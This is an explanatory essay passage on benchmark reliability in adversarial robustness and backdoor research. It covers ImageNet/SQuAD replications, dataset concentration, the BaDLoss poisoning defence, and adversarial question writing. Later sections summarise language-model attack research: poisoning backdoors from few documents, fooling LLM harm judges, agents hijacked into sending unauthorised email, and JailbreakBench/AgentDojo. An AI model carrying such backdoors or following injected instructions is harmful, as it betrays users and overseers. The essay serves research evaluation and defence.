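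Miller and colleagues could not find out what made the new text so hard. Differences in answer types would predict a loss of only two or three points on Reddit, and differences in sentence structure would predict a loss of about two. Other researchers had trained models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of these beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon text but still did much worse than people, and many of the others gained little or nothing from the extra data.

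### Does robustness to artificial changes help with natural ones?

Researchers have built several other test sets to study distribution shift in images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, artificial fog or snow, or digital damage such as heavy compression. These changes are called synthetic because they alter existing pictures, as adversarial attacks do. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R use unaltered pictures from elsewhere, so their shifts are called natural. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

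Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. A more accurate model usually does better on any test set, so they measured how far each model f exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

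Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard images, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, β is the trend among ordinary models, and ρ is effective robustness. On the line that Recht and colleagues found, a model with 80% accuracy on the standard images should get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 70.6%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse than the one it replaces, because a defence may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each altered model f′ with the original f:

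τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

They found almost no correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match). The correlation was 0.24 for robustness to damage such as noise and blur. The other natural test sets gave similar results.

ImageNetV2 may not be the best dataset for finding such a link. No accurate model beat its trend by more than about 2 points, so there was little variation to predict. The attacks were also weak, with a maximum L-infinity budget of 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget.

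Tests on two sets of videos show a more mixed picture. A model had to classify neighbouring frames, and only its worst answer counted. Adversarially trained models beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ones on the same tests. They were more consistent between frames, but had lost too much ordinary accuracy to score higher overall.

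Adversarial training did help on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model beat the trend by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Training on far more data was the only method that helped with several kinds of natural shift, though not for every model. It had little effect on ImageNetV2, where the largest improvement cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

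The 204 models all date from 2020 or earlier, so they do not include the networks that now lead the ImageNet robustness ranking. The 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues suggests that newer robust models still have the problem, but it used generated pictures, so it did not test natural shift.

Given these results, high robust accuracy is poor evidence that a model will cope with unfamiliar photographs. Adversarial research still has a purpose. Taori and colleagues say that adversarial examples are a real security problem, whether or not resistance to them helps with anything else.

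Their results also suggest caution about test sets made from one model's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its pictures did little better than guessing. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Something similar happened with Swag, a language dataset filtered in the same way. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, against 85% for a human expert, and BERT reached 86% two months later. A fixed collection of adversarial images made for one network could likewise become easy for newer networks, even if those networks are not robust to fresh attacks.

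### How concentrated is the use of datasets?

The replications tested whether scores on ImageNet and SQuAD were sound, but did not examine whether researchers choose too narrow a range of datasets.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language, using results collected by the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language and 21% in vision appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. Among datasets of all ages, the same was true of the most popular 10% in language and 5% in vision. The 2018 figures are probably the fairer measure, because older datasets have had more time to appear in papers.

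In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues studied who makes the popular datasets. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, a few prominent organisations had introduced a large share of them, and this share had grown over time. Researchers were also increasingly using some datasets for tasks other than those they were made for, as attack researchers did with ImageNet. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets made for particular tasks.

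Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, matched nearly 17,500 papers with the datasets they used. In each of four fields (language, vision, robotics and general machine learning), more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the KITTI dataset. The matching was automatic, but 92.5% of a sample of 200 matches were correct.

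Research on backdoor defences may be even more concentrated on a few datasets, given how many of its papers rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Some concentration is necessary, because a benchmark is useful only if many people report results on it, but it becomes harmful if different methods would have performed best on other datasets.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that factors other than a method's quality, such as the choice of tasks, often make it look superior. On several widely used sets of benchmarks, they found that choosing different tasks could considerably change how methods ranked.

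Suppose two defences have these robust accuracies:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 92% | 58% | 60% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Defence B | 88% | 52% | 65% | 28% | 58.25% |

A paper that uses MNIST and CIFAR-10 would report averages of 75% for A and 70% for B, and recommend A. One that uses GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet would report 40% for A and 46.5% for B, and recommend B. Over all four datasets, the two averages are almost equal. A has the higher average on two of the six possible pairs of datasets, and B on the other four.

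Suppose method A is better than method B on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but worse on other datasets. If most researchers use those two, they will spend the next few years improving A and forget about B. New test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 would not reveal the mistake, because A is better on those too. A successful replication is therefore weak evidence that researchers tested on a wide enough range of datasets.

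Rankings do change from one dataset to another, as they did for the *Robust Principles* method between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for the Metasift backdoor defence between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k.

Using more datasets reduces the problem. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed an existing comparison of methods under many combinations of reasonable choices. The choice of datasets and performance measure accounted for much of the variation in the rankings, and the rankings varied more with fewer datasets. According to *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), when researchers compare many models, even modest changes to the set of tasks can change which one ranks first.

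A small set of tasks can still give the right ranking if researchers choose it well. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measured the correlation between rankings from parts of a benchmark and rankings from the whole, where 1 means the order is identical. The correlation averaged 0.816 for randomly chosen tasks but fell as low as 0.54. It was 0.638 for only the hardest tasks, because tasks that every system fails cannot show which is better. Tasks of medium difficulty worked best. The same reasoning suggests that a dataset on which every defence scores near zero adds little to a comparison, though knowing that they all fail may still be useful.

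### Why the replications do not settle the matter for defences

ImageNetV2 and the new SQuAD test sets measure how well models handle unaltered inputs. A defence's score also depends on the attack used to test it, and researchers reuse attacks as well as test sets. For example, the small gains from adding MeanSparse to hardened networks disappeared under a better attack on the same datasets. Those gains might still have appeared if the old attack had been run on new images.

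Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy on the original and new test sets fit the trend for ordinary models almost exactly. But they measured its accuracy on unaltered images, so the result shows only that adversarial training gave it no extra help with the new images, not whether its robust accuracy would be the same on them.

Miller and colleagues ran Jia and Liang's AddSent attack on the SQuAD models. Ordinary F1 explained 99% of the variation between models on the new Wikipedia questions and 89% on Amazon reviews, but only about 73% under AddSent and 79% under the weaker AddOneSent attack. Better models tended to resist the attacks better, but an ordinary score is a less reliable guide to performance under attack than to performance on new text. The attacks used the original SQuAD paragraphs, so it remains unclear whether a ranking of models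 under attack would hold on new paragraphs.

The explanations for the lack of adaptive overfitting may also apply less well to defences. If ordinary models avoid it because they are so similar, defences are less protected, because their designs vary more and include detectors, added noise and rounding. This variety gives researchers more chances to find a defence that does well by luck on a particular combination of test set and attack.

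For backdoors, the training data matters as much as the test data. Both replications tested existing models on new examples without retraining them. Whether a backdoor defence works can depend on the number of classes, the size of the images and the number of poisoned examples. The training set determines all three, so new test images for CIFAR-10 would not change them.

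## What would make security results depend less on a few datasets?

Researchers could rely less on a few datasets without giving up shared ones. The cheapest improvement is to tune a defence on one dataset and test it, with the same settings, on another with a different image size and number of classes. Paying people to write new questions that current models get wrong costs much more, and it makes the questions harder without making the texts more varied. Keeping test data secret makes overfitting and cheating harder but doesn't widen the range of tasks.

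### Why keep shared datasets at all?

Shared datasets make methods comparable. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that these datasets are also useful for quickly checking a new method, and as a first step before expensive or risky real-world tests.

Public datasets also save work. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. A public dataset removes part of the rebuilding, and published code and trained models can remove most of the rest.

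Fixed images and a numerical budget also allow simple checks for mistakes, several of which Carlini and colleagues list. A larger budget should make an attack succeed more often, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should usually do better than one that doesn't. If a result fails one of these checks, the attack is probably flawed, and a reader can see this without understanding the defence.

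### Are attacks on language models harder to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that attack research has moved away from precisely defined problems. They call small pixel changes a "toy" problem, but one with clear rules. They consider the problems researchers now study on general-purpose language models less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The paper first circulated in 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

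Many attacks on language models aim at "harmful" text, which, unlike a wrong label, has no formal definition. The 8/255 budget also has no natural equivalent here, because developers want the model never to write such text, whatever the input. But some attacks on language models have clearer goals. In the 2025 experiment that needed only about 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor made models write gibberish, which is easy to recognise. Rando and colleagues themselves note that attacks on AI agents often have a clear goal, such as making the agent send an email without permission. The older problems were also less well defined than they look, since many synonym attacks changed the meaning of the text.

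Their second premise is that strong attacks are harder to find. Gradients help less with text than with images, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do. A defender therefore cannot trust a standard program to come close to the worst case. Part of this difficulty comes from text itself, and researchers who attacked SQuAD models faced it too. General-purpose models add to it because the attacker may write any input, while an attack on SQuAD had to leave the correct answer unchanged.

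The argument that evaluation has become harder is the strongest of the three. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. The judge may count any response other than a refusal as harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters responses much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score even though both miss the same harmful responses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two groups that test a model of the same name a month apart may be testing different versions.

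Rando and colleagues divide their three premises into seven difficulties and consider six research areas. Only one area, poisoning and backdoors, has all seven. One reason is that a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers cannot train a clean copy for comparison. They can still train clean copies of smaller models, as in the 2025 poisoning experiment, which used models with up to 13 billion weights.

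The evidence supports the three premises better than it supports the claim in the paper's title that the field "is not making any progress". Progress that is hard to measure may still exist. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that most still fail against a determined attacker.

They also discuss the objection that researchers have just moved from an artificial problem to the real one. They respond that each paper should state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm may be enough for the first aim, but the second needs narrow problems with exact rules. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those narrow problems, there is little hope of solving the broader ones.

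That argument depends on lessons from narrow problems carrying over to broad ones. The evidence from images is mixed. Researchers learned how to expose weak defences by studying small pixel changes, but robustness to those changes was a poor predictor of how well models handled unfamiliar photographs.

Support for the paper is easier to find than a rebuttal. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) was written independently at about the same time and reaches similar conclusions. Carlini and colleagues also agree, but their support is less independent because Carlini is an author of both papers.

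If Rando and colleagues are right, security research needs a larger number of precise benchmarks. The four remedies below keep that precision but address different problems.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune on one dataset, test on another | Settings that work on only one dataset | Both datasets may be unlike real data | A second set of experiments |
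| Choose datasets that differ | Methods that win only on one kind of data | Tuning to well-known test sets | Computing power |
| Write questions against a model | Tests that have become too easy | A narrow range of source texts | Writers and checkers |
| Keep the test secret | Overfitting and leaked answers | A narrow range of tasks | Running other people's models |

### Tune on one dataset and test on another

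In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10 to choose the settings of a backdoor defence, then ran the defence on GTSRB without further tuning. GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10, classes of unequal size, and images of up to 250 by 250 pixels.

Their defence, BaDLoss, relies on the fact that a network learns poisoned images at an unusual speed, sometimes faster than ordinary images and sometimes more slowly. The defender needs 250 training images that are certainly clean. BaDLoss trains a network for 30 passes through the data and records the loss of every image after each pass, which gives a list sᵢ of 30 numbers for image i. It then computes

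aᵢ = (1/50) Σ ‖sᵢ − g‖₂,

where the sum runs over the 50 clean images whose lists g are closest to sᵢ. A high score means that the network learned image i unlike any clean image. The defence discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Alex and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, first one at a time and then all in the same training set. The table gives average attack success rates.

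| Defence | CIFAR-10, single attacks | GTSRB, single attacks | CIFAR-10, all attacks together | GTSRB, all attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 74.4% | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 32.7% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 9.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 80.8% |

BaDLoss was the best of the three defenses against single attacks on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse was the worst. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse was the best, which tests on CIFAR-10 alone would not have shown. Against all the attacks together, BaDLoss did almost as well on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10. These two results are much better evidence for BaDLoss than the CIFAR-10 result alone.

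The comparison between defences is less fair than the comparison between datasets, because several rival defences ran with their default settings while BaDLoss had settings chosen on CIFAR-10. The attacks also changed between datasets. Alex and colleagues left one attack out of the GTSRB tests because its trigger was hard to make for images of different sizes. They also raised the poisoning rate of a patch attack from 1% to 2% and that of a single-pixel attack from 1% to 4%, because the triggers were harder to learn on larger images. A real attacker could make the same adjustments, but they mean that the tests differed in more than the dataset.

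Even at the higher rate, the single-pixel attack succeeded on only 1% of GTSRB images when used alone, but on 93% when the training set also contained the other attacks. The researchers suggest that the patch attack, which used the same corner, had made the network sensitive to that area.

This remedy takes little work beyond running the experiments again. It does require discipline, because researchers who dislike the second result may change the defence. If they do, they have tuned the defence on the second dataset and need a third for an unbiased test.

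### Choose datasets that differ

Adding datasets helps only if they differ in ways that might affect the result. The table compares the usual image sets.

| Dataset | Classes | Average training images per class | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 3,072 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 912 | varies |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 12,288 |
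| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281 | 150,528 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are a poor pair for testing a backdoor defence because both have ten classes, thousands of images per class and very small images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k differ in all three respects, so a defence that fails on both is probably weak in general. But if it fails only on ImageNet-1k, it is unclear whether the cause is the number of classes, the image size or something else.

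Two reduced versions of ImageNet-1k would help separate these causes. One could keep 100 classes at full resolution, cutting the number of images by about 90%. The other could keep all 1,000 classes but shrink the images to 64 by 64 pixels, cutting the number of values per image by about 92%. If a defence worked on the 100 classes of large images but failed on the 1,000 classes of small ones, image size would be an unlikely cause. Experiments like these might also explain why Metasift worked on ImageNet-1k but ruined models trained on CIFAR-100.

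Researchers have a practical reason to avoid unfamiliar datasets. The first person to use one has no earlier results to compare with and must rerun all the rival defences. Longjohn and colleagues note that researchers usually choose whatever earlier papers used, although other good datasets exist. They suggest that websites that store datasets let people search by task and by the make-up of the data. Better search would make suitable datasets easier to find, but researchers would still have to run the extra experiments. Conferences could do more by asking for results on at least one large dataset when a paper claims that a defence works in general.

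### Write questions against a model

Reading comprehension researchers have tried to replace old questions with ones that models still get wrong. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such dataset, now called AdversarialQA. A crowd worker read a SQuAD paragraph, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question. If its answer had an F1 of more than 40% against the worker's, it counted as correct and the worker tried again. The dataset kept only questions that the model got wrong.

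Bartolo and colleagues repeated this with BiDAF, BERT and the stronger RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

Some of the questions were hard only for one copy of a model. The BERT model that the workers played against got none of its test questions exactly right, by design. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, it got 18.9% right. Newer models also did better on the questions. RoBERTa scored 73.2% F1 on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5%.

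Harder questions were also more often faulty. The researchers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. In this check, 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa failed. The researchers removed these from the test sets, though they accept that some were probably valid. Without the check, the test sets would have included bad questions, just as test sets made from ImageNet models' mistakes can include wrong labels.

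Researchers also hoped that training on such questions would make models more reliable elsewhere. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages. Workers trying to fool a model earned a 15-cent bonus for each success, enough to double their pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

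The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match scores. The middle column is for training on a random sample of questions from the workers who tried to fool BERT, including questions that failed to fool it.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
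|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved results on test sets made the same way, including DROP, whose question writers also had to beat a model. On other test sets, it usually did worse than training on ordinary questions. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets.

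Keeping only the questions that fooled the model made results worse on most test sets. The workers' incentives may explain this, because they learned what the model was good at and avoided it. They wrote fewer questions about dates and people, so a model that learns from their questions is trained on a distorted sample of what people ask.

Bartolo and colleagues were more optimistic, partly because their best results came from questions written against the weak BiDAF model. BERT trained on those questions scored 80.6% F1 on SQuAD, close to the 82.7% it scored when trained on the same number of SQuAD questions. When trained on questions written against RoBERTa, it scored only 71.7%. In both studies, then, questions designed to beat a strong model were a poor substitute for ordinary training data.

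These datasets may still make good tests, especially if researchers renew them. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a website where people write examples to fool the best current models over several rounds, and *Dynatask* (2022) extends the site so people can create new tasks. A changing test is harder to overfit, but Longjohn and colleagues point out that scores from different dates may not be comparable. Researchers can deal with this by numbering each version and rerunning older models, though this takes more work.

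Writing harder questions does little to reduce dependence on one kind of text. AdversarialQA uses SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs, and Kaushik and colleagues used the opening words of Wikipedia articles. The scores of models trained on SQuAD fell far more on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia articles, so ordinary questions about other kinds of text may reveal more than harder questions about Wikipedia.

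Image researchers already have an equivalent of the changing test, because an adaptive attack creates new inputs for each model. Only the original photographs stay the same, and using more varied datasets would change those too.

### Keep the test secret

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a general service for testing language models that works much like SQuAD's leaderboard. Researchers submit a model instead of reporting their own scores, and the service runs all the models under the same conditions. It also measures each model's speed, memory use and robustness, and lets others try the models afterwards.

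A security benchmark can keep its test set secret, but the defences it tests must not be secret. A test set is also a poor secret by the standard that Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, because it is hard to replace and repeated scoring gradually reveals information about it. TrojAI limited how often teams could submit detectors, and found little sign that the detectors had overfitted to its secret models.

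Keeping a dataset secret also makes it less useful for new experiments. Bartolo and colleagues needed a SQuAD test set but could not get the official one, so they split the public development set in half. Attack researchers have the same problem. A sensible compromise is to publish one set for developing attacks and defences and keep another private for occasional checks.

The replications found little overfitting to reused test sets among ordinary ImageNet and SQuAD models, so keeping the test sets secret would probably have changed the rankings little. Secrecy matters more for language models that may have seen public test answers during training. But a secret set of CIFAR-10 images would not show whether results hold for larger images.

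### What is replacing ImageNet and SQuAD?

Little has replaced the old image sets, either in papers on backdoors or in the best-known rankings of adversarial defences.

Language research has changed more, moving from SQuAD to datasets such as Alpaca, OpenOrca and AdvBench. Rando and colleagues also cite two test sets from 2024: JailbreakBench, an open benchmark for attempts to make language models produce harmful text, and AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on AI agents.

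AgentDojo keeps more of SQuAD's precision because a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action and whether it still completed the user's task. These checks correspond roughly to attack success and clean accuracy. But Rando and colleagues say that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environment is only a simulation.

It is not yet clear whether researchers are again concentrating on a few datasets. Finding out would require a count for 2025 and 2026 like the one Abad and colleagues made for backdoor defences. The conditions are similar, though. New environments take a lot of work to build, and researchers want scores they can compare with earlier papers. Several of the tests also share authors. Tramèr co-wrote both JailbreakBench and AgentDojo, and Croce, who helped create AutoAttack and RobustBench, also co-wrote JailbreakBench.
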